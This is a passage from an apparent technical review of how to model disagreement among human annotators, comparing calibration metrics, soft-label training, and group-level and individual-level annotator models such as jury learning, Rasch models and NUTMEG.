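| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

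The last column has perfect scores on the new measures by construction, because it compares the shares with themselves. Temperature scaling almost eliminated RoBERTa's ECE but reduced the mean distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of items with very large errors, but also the number with almost none. The average signed entropy error went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from being more certain than people to being less certain.

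Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, because it gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves. This makes the ECE result look better than it should, and the temperature was not tuned to minimise the distribution error. The experiment shows that a model can look almost perfectly calibrated to the majority label and still be far from the shares of annotators who chose each label. It does not show how much better a temperature fitted to label distributions would do.

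Some distribution error is unavoidable when the shares come from a limited number of labels. To measure this error, Baan and colleagues estimated the shares from 20 of the 100 votes and compared them with the shares from all 100. The errors were much smaller than those of RoBERTa, with or without scaling.

### Training on soft labels

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of neural network on the CIFAR-10H images, once with the original single labels and once with soft labels. On the 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. On a set of less similar photographs, in which zebras counted as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Soft labels thus improved the networks' probabilities much more than they improved the networks' choice of label.

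Any method that makes a network less certain might have helped, so Peterson and colleagues also compared soft labels with simpler alternatives. They took networks already trained on the 50,000 images and trained them further on CIFAR-10H. The table gives the cross-entropy for one of these networks, VGG. The last column gives its cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs with one label each.

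| Labels used for further training | Held-out human labels | Original labels of the same images | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Blends of two images and their labels | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Average human distribution for the category | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Human distribution for the image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Knowing which images people find confusing was more useful than knowing which categories they confuse. But whether soft labels helped depended on the reference. They had no benefit when measured against the original labels of the held-out images, though they did help on CIFAR-10.1.

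In more recent experiments, training on the shares also brought models closer to them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10H and measured a cross-entropy against the human labels of 0.51 with soft labels and 0.73 with majority labels. Label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability to the other labels on every image, gave 0.63. Singh and colleagues instead measured distance from the shares by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which fell with soft labels by 32% on hard CIFAR-10H images, 16% on a politeness dataset and 13% on ChaosNLI. They give 32% as the average, but the three results average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

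These results are weak evidence that the shares are the right target, since training a model on a target usually makes it better at predicting that target. They are also confounded, because collecting many labels for an image can reveal that its original label was wrong. A network trained on soft labels may therefore gain from the corrections rather than from the information about disagreement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, designed a study to separate these two effects.

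Pavlovic and colleagues chose about 5,500 images of digits, covering easy, ambiguous and hard cases. Roughly half came from MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits. A generative model had produced the rest by blending two digits, and a classifier had labelled them. An average of six annotators per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The researchers did not ask annotators for probabilities directly, an option that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) mentions, because people are poor at giving numerical estimates. They counted "unsure" as half a "yes", so an annotator who answered "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributed two thirds to 7 and one third to 1. They then averaged these contributions across annotators to get each image's soft label.

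The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the synthetic ones. Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels. The difference in results between original and majority labels measures the effect of relabelling. The difference in results between majority and soft labels measures the effect of information about disagreement, because both have the same top label. The table shows the results for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, on test images that the annotators disagreed about. Accuracy is measured against the new majority label and the Brier score against the new soft label.

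| Training labels | Handwritten: accuracy | Handwritten: Brier score | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 0.290 | 56.3% | 0.334 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 0.281 | 60.7% | 0.237 |
| Soft | 76.6% | 0.189 | 65.1% | 0.157 |

On the handwritten digits, relabelling changed little and nearly all of the improvement came from the soft labels. On the synthetic digits, relabelling lowered the Brier score by 0.097 and soft labels lowered it by a further 0.080, so comparing soft labels only with the original labels would have made their effect look more than twice as large as it was. The confounding was worse for accuracy on synthetic images that the annotators agreed about, where relabelling accounted for 14.8 of the 18.8 points LeNet gained.

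One further result does not depend on accepting the shares as the target. Each original MNIST label records which digit the writer meant to write, so it is close to a true label in the Dawid-Skene model's sense. Pavlovic and colleagues scored LeNet against these labels on the disputed handwritten images. Its Brier score was 0.425 after training on the original labels and 0.370 after training on soft ones, so the network predicted the writer's intention better when it had learned where people hesitate. The experiment was small, with about 2,100 training images and 457 test images, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending their findings to medical images or language. Digits are also an easy case for the population view, because people's hesitation over a badly written 7 has little to do with their values.

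### Careless answers and hidden groups

Label shares count every answer equally, including those from people who weren't paying attention. Baan and colleagues say that separating real disagreement from such noise is an important challenge. Nie and colleagues point out that the usual safeguards against noise don't work here, because a majority vote would remove the disagreement along with the noise, and low agreement no longer indicates bad work.

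They relied on screening instead. Applicants had to correctly label five easy pairs on which nearly everyone in an earlier round had agreed, and 40% failed. About one in ten later items was another easy pair, and the system blocked anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75%. The remaining annotators eventually got about 92% of them right. If the other 8% were random clicks, they would shift the label shares by about 0.08 on a pair that everyone reads alike and by about 0.04 on one that splits evenly between two labels. Both figures are well below RoBERTa's average distribution error of 0.26, so such carelessness cannot explain most of that error.

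However, easy pairs provide little evidence about errors on hard ones, where many attentive people may misread the same sentence. Screening may also have reduced real disagreement. The instructions warned annotators that a detector would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them, which gave them a reason to choose the answer they expected others to choose.

Asking people to justify their labels is a more direct check. For the dataset in *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. Two months later, according to Chew and colleagues, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A label that its author no longer accepts is more likely to be a mistake than one that its author still accepts.

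Another check is whether careful individuals see the same ambiguity as the crowd. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts rated the probability that objects in images belonged to a given class. Their ratings averaged about 0.75 to 0.85 for cases that were clear according to the crowd's labels, 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous cases, and 0.15 to 0.3 for wrong ones. This suggests that much of the crowd's disagreement came from the images, though a comparison of three broad categories cannot show that the exact shares are right.

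Screening and expert ratings do not address the assumption that all annotators draw their labels for an item from one distribution. Baan and colleagues call this assumption a simplification and acknowledge that a set of votes may come from subpopulations that the combined shares do not represent. If half the annotators are sure of one answer and half are sure of the other, a prediction of 0.5 has a distribution error of zero even though it matches no annotator's view.

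One reply is that 0.5 is still the right forecast for an unknown member of the pool. Another is that some tasks have no such groups. Pavlovic and colleagues expected people from different countries to read digits such as 1 and 7 differently, so they recruited annotators in France, Germany and the United States, but they found no notable regional differences.

That reply is harder to make for politeness or toxicity. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that annotators' demographic characteristics influence how they judge politeness, and take this as a sign that the disagreement is legitimate. But if the labels depend on who the annotators are, the label distribution is a correct target only for a stated population.

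## The view that groups and individuals need their own label distributions

Two comments can both split annotators 60 to 40 for different reasons. On the first comment, every annotator is unsure and would mark it toxic with probability 0.6. On the second, two communities disagree. Members of one community, who make up 60% of the annotators, mark the comment toxic 96% of the time, while members of the other do so 6% of the time.

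The two comments differ once an evaluator asks about particular annotators. For the comment that everyone is unsure about, the best forecast for any annotator is still 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.48. For the divisive comment, forecasting 0.96 for the first community and 0.06 for the second lowers the expected score from 0.48 to 0.09. A moderator who sees only the 0.6 does not learn that almost everyone in the first community finds the divisive comment toxic.

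On this view a model should predict how each group, or each person, would label an item. The overall share then follows as a weighted average:

P(label | item) = Σ_g w_g × P(label | item, g)

where w_g is the share of the population that belongs to group g. The calculation works in one direction only, because many different sets of group distributions produce the same overall share.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from DICES, a collection of rated chatbot conversations. A user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. With groups this small, the 34-point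 gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. Homan and colleagues also picked the conversation as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

### Regression with effects for raters and groups

Comparing percentages group by group soon leaves too few raters in each group, and it ignores that the same people rate many conversations. A multilevel model handles both problems by estimating all the effects together. Fitting one requires a record of who gave each label, some facts about each rater, and raters who each judged multiple conversations. DICES has all three. Its 252 raters, from the United States and India, judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. Each rater answered at least 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "unsafe" answer made the overall rating unsafe.

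Homan and colleagues assume that a rating comes from a hidden score:

score = conversation effect + rater effect + group effects + noise

The noise follows a standard normal distribution. The rating is "safe" if the score is below one threshold, "unsafe" if it is above a second, and "unsure" in between. If τ is the upper threshold and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

P(unsafe) = 1 − Φ(τ − conversation − rater − group)

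The group effects cover race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and the round of data collection. A fuller version also combines race with each of the other variables, so the effect of being a woman can differ between South Asian and East Asian raters.

The fitted coefficients give predictions for any group. The table shows the predictions for an average first-round conversation, with raters of average age who have a college degree.

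| Raters | Chance that a typical member says "unsafe" | Share of the whole group saying "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 9% | 15% |
| South Asian women | 34% | 37% |
| East Asian women | 2% | 6% |

The columns differ because raters within a group vary widely. A typical White man rarely calls the average conversation unsafe, but a minority of White men do so often and raise the group's share. The last column gives the group distribution, which requires averaging over the spread of raters as well as adding up the coefficients. Homan and colleagues report exponentiated coefficients as odds ratios. That would suit a logistic model but not one with normally distributed noise, so the table uses probabilities.

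The estimated effects of combinations of traits are imprecise. The additional effect of being both South Asian and a woman is 0.45 on the scale of the hidden score, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 1.04. Including individual differences improved predictions of ratings more than including combinations of traits did. Homan and colleagues compared models on the conversations that experts had graded for severity, using the total log probability each model gave to held-out ratings. Adding the combinations improved this total by 6, whereas letting each rater respond differently to severity improved it by 39.

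None of the reported models lets the gap between two groups depend on what a conversation is about. In most of them, the gap between Black and White raters' hidden scores is the same for every conversation in a round, once the raters' other traits are fixed. Two models let the gap vary with the severity experts assigned to a conversation, but they still imply the same gap for a reply about lynching as for an equally severe reply on any other subject. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would let the effect of race vary freely between conversations, but did not include it in these models. Such a term needs many raters from each group on every conversation.

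### Separating a comment's score from an annotator's severity

A many-facet Rasch model also adds up effects, but it describes annotators by how readily they give high ratings instead of by demographic group. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied one to 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 annotators, a dataset known as the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, for example whether it insults or dehumanises a group. The model combines the answers into one score on a scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide:

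log [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the comment's score, δ the difficulty of the question, α the annotator's severity, and τₖ the extra difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k. Just as a severe exam marker gives low marks, an annotator with high severity is less likely to give a comment a high hate rating.

Suppose a question has two answers and θ − δ − τ is 0.5 for some comment. An annotator with a severity of −1 gives the higher answer with probability 0.82, and one with a severity of 1 does so with probability 0.38. In a pool with equal numbers of both, about 60% of the answers are expected to be the higher one. Each comment has one underlying value, as in the Dawid-Skene model, but two annotators can answer differently without either having made an error. Kennedy and colleagues care more about whether each annotator is consistent than about whether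 annotators agree.

The model needs a chain of shared comments that connects all the annotators. Without one, researchers could not tell from the data whether a set of annotators gave high ratings because they were lenient or because they received worse comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave every annotator 20 new comments and 6 from a common reference set. They sent each new comment to four people, in overlapping batches that covered the whole scale. The estimated reliability was 94% for both the comments' scores and the annotators' severities.

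They then trained a neural network to predict the ten answers from a comment's text and the annotator's severity. A developer can vary the severity input to predict how more and less severe annotators would answer. The predicted scores correlated at 0.84 with the Rasch scores. But a network that predicted the score directly did almost as well, so this comparison is weak evidence of how accurately the network predicts differences between annotators.

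A model that gives each annotator a single severity also cannot represent some kinds of disagreement. If one annotator is more likely than another to give a high rating to one comment, the model implies that the same is true for every other comment. It cannot describe two annotators when one reacts more strongly to insults about religion and the other to insults about gender. Such annotators fit the model badly, and Kennedy and colleagues used measures of fit, among other indicators, to remove people who appeared to give poor labels. They may have removed some careful annotators whose views did not fit a single scale.

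### Networks that predict individual annotators

Neural networks can learn from the text which items a particular person will judge differently from others. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built a network with one output per annotator. A shared language model turns a post into a list of numbers, and a small separate layer for each annotator turns those numbers into the probability that the person would choose each label. Training uses only the labels each annotator gave, so nobody has to label every post, but the network needs many labels from each person.

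They tested it on the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators labelled 27,665 posts for hate speech. Each post had about three labels, and each annotator labelled about 4,800 posts. The table compares this network with three alternatives by F1 score, which combines the share of hate predictions that were right with the share of hateful posts the model found.

| Model | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels | Training time in minutes |
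|---|---|---|---|
| One output trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not measured | 20.5 |
| A separate network for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared network, one joint output layer | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Shared network, one layer per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Predicting each annotator's label and then taking a vote recovered the majority label better than predicting it directly. Sharing most of the network mattered because annotators with few labels benefited from everyone else's. However, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not score the majority-trained network against individual labels, so their results don't show how much better separate outputs predict individuals' labels than a single output would, the comparison that matters most for the third view.

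The method did less well on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts in which 82 annotators marked emotions. It beat the majority-trained network on two of six emotions. Many annotators had too few labels for the method to learn from. In the training data, 29 of them had fewer than 1,000 labels, and positive labels were rare, at 1.6% for fear. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the method beat the majority-trained network on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

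A separate output for each person becomes impractical with thousands of annotators. The usual alternative is an annotator embedding, a short list of numbers that the network learns for each person and combines with its representation of the text. People who label similarly can end up with similar embeddings, so the network can learn something about a person from others' labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) borrowed this design from film recommendation systems. Its network combines three embeddings, one each for the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups. The group embedding helps when a person has labelled few comments, and the individual one captures how that person differs from their groups.

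Gordon and colleagues trained their network on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments. When it predicted individuals' ratings of new comments, the network was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard network that gave everyone the same prediction. A version that was given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators, which almost closed the gap between these groups.

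To use the network, a developer chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The program repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them within each jury. Its verdict is the median of these averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect on it. On 550 comments with ten actual ratings each, the average predicted for those ten people was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard network.

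To get a label distribution from a jury, an evaluator needs to average each juror's predicted probabilities. The program can also report the share of sampled juries that reached each verdict, but this differs from the share of people who would choose that label. If 70% of a large group would call a comment toxic, about 88% of randomly drawn twelve-person juries would have a majority that calls it toxic. The network that Gordon and colleagues tested predicts one expected rating per juror, so it would need an output for each possible rating to supply the jurors' individual probabilities.

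Xu and Jurgens describe several later designs in this family. One, DEM-MoE, passes annotators' predictions through specialised subnetworks to capture combinations of demographic traits. Another generates a small set of extra network weights for each annotator instead of storing an embedding.

### Predicting the people whom a comment targets

Annotator identities are often unavailable, and storing them alongside opinions on hate speech raises privacy concerns. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) instead described each annotator in plain English. Their network's input is a few sentences about the annotator's age, race, politics, religion and experience online, such as whether they think toxic posts are a problem, followed by the comment. From this it predicts the annotator's rating. A second network predicts which group the comment might harm. The two networks are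 combined to predict how members of that group would rate the comment, because Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue that these people are the most affected and often know the most about the harm.

Fleisig and colleagues used the same ratings as Gordon and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison of the average errors.

| Information about the annotator | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
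|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | not tested | 0.69 |
| Demographics and identity | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Survey answers improved the predictions about as much as demographics did. Three facts (race, social media use, and whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem) did as well as the full set of demographic facts, with both scoring 0.79. ID numbers made the predictions worse, probably because a language model can use a description better than an arbitrary number.

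Part of the gain from descriptions may still come from recognising individuals. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full description nearly identifies a person. Fleisig and colleagues separated training and test data by comment, so most test annotators had probably also rated comments in the training data. The figure of 0.69 may therefore be too optimistic for people who are absent from the training data.

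For members of the targeted group, the error in the predicted average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The system's weak point is identifying the target, because when the second network misses a group, the system predicts the opinions of the wrong people. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the network's choice of groups was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%.

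### Grouping annotators by their behaviour

Many datasets identify annotators only by anonymous numbers. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested grouping such annotators by how often they agree, which would also reduce the number of outputs a network needs. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* for 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They scored how well each pair of annotators agreed on the items both had labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. They then subtracted the score from 1 to get a distance and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group annotators with similar distances. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, eleven annotators formed clusters of three, three and five.

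Belay and colleagues then take a vote within each cluster on every item its members labelled, and train a network with one output per cluster. They report that this classified texts better than either training on the majority vote or modelling every annotator. But they scored the predictions against majority labels, so their experiments support clustering as a way to predict the majority label and don't show whether the clusters represent distinct points of view.

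Several choices in the method would also distort a label distribution. The vote within each cluster hides disagreement among its members, so if three clusters each have a label for an item, the overall share for any label can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. The number of clusters is set to the smallest number of labels on any item, preferably an odd number to avoid ties, regardless of how many viewpoints exist. Two annotators who share only a few items can look similar or different by chance. An evaluator could avoid the first problem by keeping the individual labels in each cluster and predicting their shares.

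### NUTMEG: one truth for each group

Any of these models can learn from careless labels as if they were opinions. *NUTMEG* combines group differences with the error correction of MACE, in which an annotator either copies the true label or spams. In NUTMEG, the label to copy depends on the annotator's group. The model needs a group for each annotator, which may come from a questionnaire or from clustering, and it treats the labels as the result of four steps:

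1. For each item i and group k, draw a true label Tᵢₖ, with all labels equally likely.
2. For each annotator j who labels the item, decide whether this person spams, with probability 1 − θⱼ. The parameter θⱼ is the annotator's competence.
3. If the annotator does not spam, the label is the true label of the annotator's own group.
4. If the annotator spams, draw the label from a personal distribution ξⱼ that ignores the item.

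Fitting the model means inferring the group truths and the annotators' competences from the observed labels. Suppose four annotators from a majority group mark a comment acceptable and one from a minority group marks it toxic. All five have a competence of 0.9 and choose between the two labels at random when they spam. MACE, which assumes a single truth, gives a probability of about 0.0001 that the comment is toxic, so the dissenter was almost certainly spamming. NUTMEG gives "acceptable" for the majority with near certainty and "toxic" for the minority with probability 0.95.

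In a simulation, NUTMEG estimated annotators' competence more accurately than MACE (correlations of 0.81 and 0.58 with the true values). The simulation had 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so each annotator gave about 17. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups held opposite views from 0 to 100%, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%. As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE, Dawid-Skene and majority voting recovered the minority's true labels less often. NUTMEG continued to recover most of them, and did almost as well as before on the majority's labels.

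NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because of missing data. With five labels per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of the items have no minority label. NUTMEG fills these gaps by finding other items on which the remaining groups hold the same view and averaging the missing group's estimated views on those items. It does not use the item's text. If the minority agrees with the majority on four items in five, NUTMEG will predict agreement on every item without a minority label, including those where the groups actually disagree.

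A second simulation measured how many labels per item it takes to infer a minority's true labels when the groups disagree on a fifth of the items and annotators spam 10% of the time. The majority's true labels would be correct for the minority on 80% of items. NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy with five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but needed more than 15 when the minority made up 10%.

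NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when it was rare and underestimated it when it was nearly universal. The researchers attribute this to the large effect of a few contrary labels at the extremes. The first step probably also contributes, because it draws the groups' truths independently. With two possible labels, the prior probability that two groups disagree on an item is therefore one half. NUTMEG can then treat one careless label from an item's only minority annotator as the minority's view.

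The test on real data used POPQUORN, in which annotators of known gender, age, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. The researchers trained networks with one output per group on the labels that NUTMEG inferred. They then compared the predicted probabilities with each group's label distribution in the test data, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Nie and colleagues used. For politeness, networks trained on NUTMEG's labels made better predictions than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels of individual annotators. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant, which the researchers interpret as a sign that opinions about offensiveness did not vary systematically by group.

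These tests are more demanding than those of Gordon and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues in one respect, because none of the test annotators had contributed to the training data. But NUTMEG's central assumption is that each community has one true label and annotators make occasional errors. Of the two comments at the start of this section, this fits only the divisive one. For the comment that makes everyone hesitate, NUTMEG still infers a single answer within each group and treats the other 40% of labels as spam. Its posterior for a group's truth is therefore not that group's label distribution, and an evaluator who wants the distribution has to calculate it from the labels, as the researchers did for their test.

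### Predictions for a chosen mix of people

All of these models can forecast labels for a population other than the one that labelled the data. They differ in what the evaluator has to average and in what they can predict for someone who has not labelled anything yet.

| Model | Distribution for a chosen mix | Prediction for a new annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel regression | Average over raters within each group, then weight the groups | The group's distribution |
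| Rasch model | Average over the severities found in the mix | Average over all severities |
| One output per annotator | Average the outputs of the chosen annotators | None, except by borrowing others' outputs |
| Jury learning, with an output for each rating | Average the jurors' probabilities | Possible from group embeddings alone |
| Annotator descriptions, with an output for each rating | Average over descriptions that match the mix | Possible from the person's description |
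| Behaviour-based clusters | Weight the clusters' predicted shares | None until the person has labelled some items |
| NUTMEG | Weight the predictions of a network with one output per group | The prediction for the person's group |

Changing the mix moves the forecast for the divisive comment but not for the one that makes everyone hesitate. These forecasts depend on how well the model predicts each group's label distribution, which most of the experiments did not measure. F1 scores ignore how confident a prediction is. Average absolute error is lowest when the prediction is the median of a person's likely ratings, so it does not show whether the model has the probabilities of those ratings right. Of the experiments with neural networks described here, only NUTMEG's test on POPQUORN compared predicted probabilities with groups' label distributions. The choice of who should be in the mix also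 cannot come from a model.

### New annotators and small groups

The obvious objection to this view is that it divides the data into ever smaller groups. DICES sorts its 252 raters by two genders, eight categories of race or ethnicity, three of age and three of education, which makes 144 possible combinations. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous. Homan and colleagues estimate that lower education has a large effect among them, but the interval around that estimate is also consistent with no effect. In the data that Gordon and colleagues used, 54 of the 11,262 test annotators were conservative Hispanic men.

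Partial pooling is the standard reply. The model uses a person's own labels as far as they go and relies on the group for the rest. In a simple version with n labels from one person,

estimate = group average + n / (n + k) × (own average − group average)

where k is the variance of the noise in a single label divided by the variance between people in the group. The spread of raters in DICES would make k about 1.5 if researchers could observe the hidden scores directly. One rating would then count for 40% and the group average for 60%, while 20 ratings would count for 93%. Actual ratings are coarser than the hidden scores, so in practice the group average keeps more influence. A new annotator has no ratings and gets the group average. Small groups can borrow from the whole pool in the same way. Xu and Jurgens cite a comparison of annotation models in which partial pooling struck the best balance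 between flexibility and accuracy on new data.

Borrowing can misrepresent anyone who is unlike the rest of their group. Gordon and colleagues warn that a network may borrow too much and erase the views of small groups, while its users believe those groups are represented. They found no sign of this in the larger groups they checked, and their program does not fill jury seats from groups with too few annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using predicted opinions to decide where to collect more labels, not to replace asking people.

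Researchers also disagree about how to spend a fixed budget for labels. Homan and colleagues suggest that each rater judge fewer items so that more people can judge each one, which helps to estimate how groups label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues want enough labels from each annotator to learn how that person labels. NUTMEG's simulations support collecting labels from every group for each item, which happens slowly when annotators are added at random.

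### Groups fixed in advance

Researchers usually choose the groups before they look at the labels, and their choice may miss the divisions that matter. The Indigenous category in DICES combines people from American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander backgrounds. Its "Other" category contains four Middle Eastern or North African raters, one who chose "other" and two who preferred not to answer. An average over such a group may describe none of its members, and people who hold this view make the same objection to averaging over the whole population. Xu and Jurgens call it an ecological fallacy to assume that a group's pattern holds for each person in it.

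Models with individual effects address part of this objection, because they allow a person's labels to differ from what is typical of their group. Clustering annotators by their labelling behaviour addresses more of it, since this can find divisions that were not covered in any questionnaire. An evaluator who wants a forecast for a whole population still needs the weights in the formula at the start of this section. A census can supply them for age or gender, but for a cluster of annotators who happen to agree, someone has to find out how many people in the population would judge as they do.

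## How much disagreement reflects stable differences between people

When 100 annotators split 60 to 40 on whether a comment is toxic, separate forecasts for groups or individuals improve on a single forecast of 0.6 only if the annotators differ in a lasting way. This can be tested by having the same people label the comment again a month later. If all of them are unsure and answer "toxic" with probability 0.6 each time, a person repeats their first answer 52% of the time, which is also how often two different people agree. If the 60 and the 40 instead have settled views, everyone repeats their first answer.

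People can also differ consistently when an item has only one true label, since someone who has misread the instructions will repeat the same wrong answer. Repeated labels can therefore show whether separate distributions for different people would improve forecasts, but not whether their differences come from views or errors.

The calculation compares how often people contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other:

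stable share = 1 − (rate at which one person's two answers differ / rate at which two people's answers differ)

The share is 0 if everyone is equally unsure and 1 if everyone has a settled view. A perfect forecast of the label distribution has an expected Brier score equal to the rate at which two people disagree, and a perfect forecast for each person has one equal to the rate at which people disagree with themselves. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer and that their views haven't changed. The share will be too high if they remember and too low if their views have changed.

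### People who label the same items twice

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers in the United States label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. Earlier annotators had disagreed about every item. The items came from four tasks: offensive language, sentiment, inference between sentences, and anaphora (here, whether a phrase refers to anything; the "it" in "it is raining" does not). In a similar experiment, reported in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 speakers of German and English judge 96 texts for hate speech and repeat the task two to eight weeks later. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to the agreement rates from both experiments.

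| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Inference between sentences | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |
| Hate speech (separate experiment) | 64.2% | 74.5% | 29% |

By this estimate, most of the disagreement would also appear if the same person answered twice. Across the four tasks, perfect knowledge of every annotator would lower the expected Brier score only from 0.33 to 0.26. The stable share of disagreement was largest for inference between sentences, which doesn't support the common assumption that social judgments depend most on who is asked. However, the samples are too small to rank the tasks reliably.

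Self-agreement on hate speech varied widely between people, from 20% to 91.6%. Random clicking between two labels would give about 50%, so the lowest figure may come from a problem with the data. Without that person, the average would be about 77%. The majority label was more stable than most individuals' labels, but it still changed on 11.6% of the texts, even though the same people voted both times.

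Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues also hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to identify why people disagreed on individual items. An item would count as subjective if people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and as ambiguous if they disagreed both with each other and with themselves. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relation to the agreement rates, and the two researchers often disagreed with each other, with Cohen's kappa between 0.02 and 0.47. Researchers can thus use repeated labels to estimate how much of the disagreement across a set of items is stable, but so far they haven't managed to identify its cause on any one item this way.

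When people change their answers, the changes can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had designed the scheme, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the low figures. In two of the myths, the same function began one step earlier or later in another round about twice as often as expected by chance. Some apparent inconsistency may therefore come from a fairly settled reading with vague boundaries. But the study covers only one reader, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern.

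### A model with four sources of variation

The stable share does not distinguish an annotator who is strict about everything from one who objects to particular comments. Chew and colleagues separate the two with a measurement model based on methods from psychology and survey research. In its additive form, annotator i's answer to item j on occasion t depends on a hidden score:

score = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + δᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼₜ

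Here μ is the meaning that annotators share, β the item's difficulty, ρ the annotator's general tendency, and σ situational noise such as tiredness. The remaining term, δ, is a lasting difference in how this annotator reads this item. Chew and colleagues look for signs of δ in the alignment between annotators, that is, in whether some pairs regularly accept each other's labels while others do not.

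Labels alone cannot separate all five terms. Both μ and β belong to the item, so we can estimate only their sum. If each person labels each item once, we cannot separate δ from σ either, so we cannot distinguish an unusual reading from a slip.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to the 500 sentence pairs in VariErr, whose four annotators later reviewed each other's labels and explanations as well as their own. Their test for a single truth models the chance that judge k accepts annotator i's label for item j:

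log [P(accept) / P(reject)] = α + itemⱼ + annotatorᵢ + judgeₖ + pairᵢₖ

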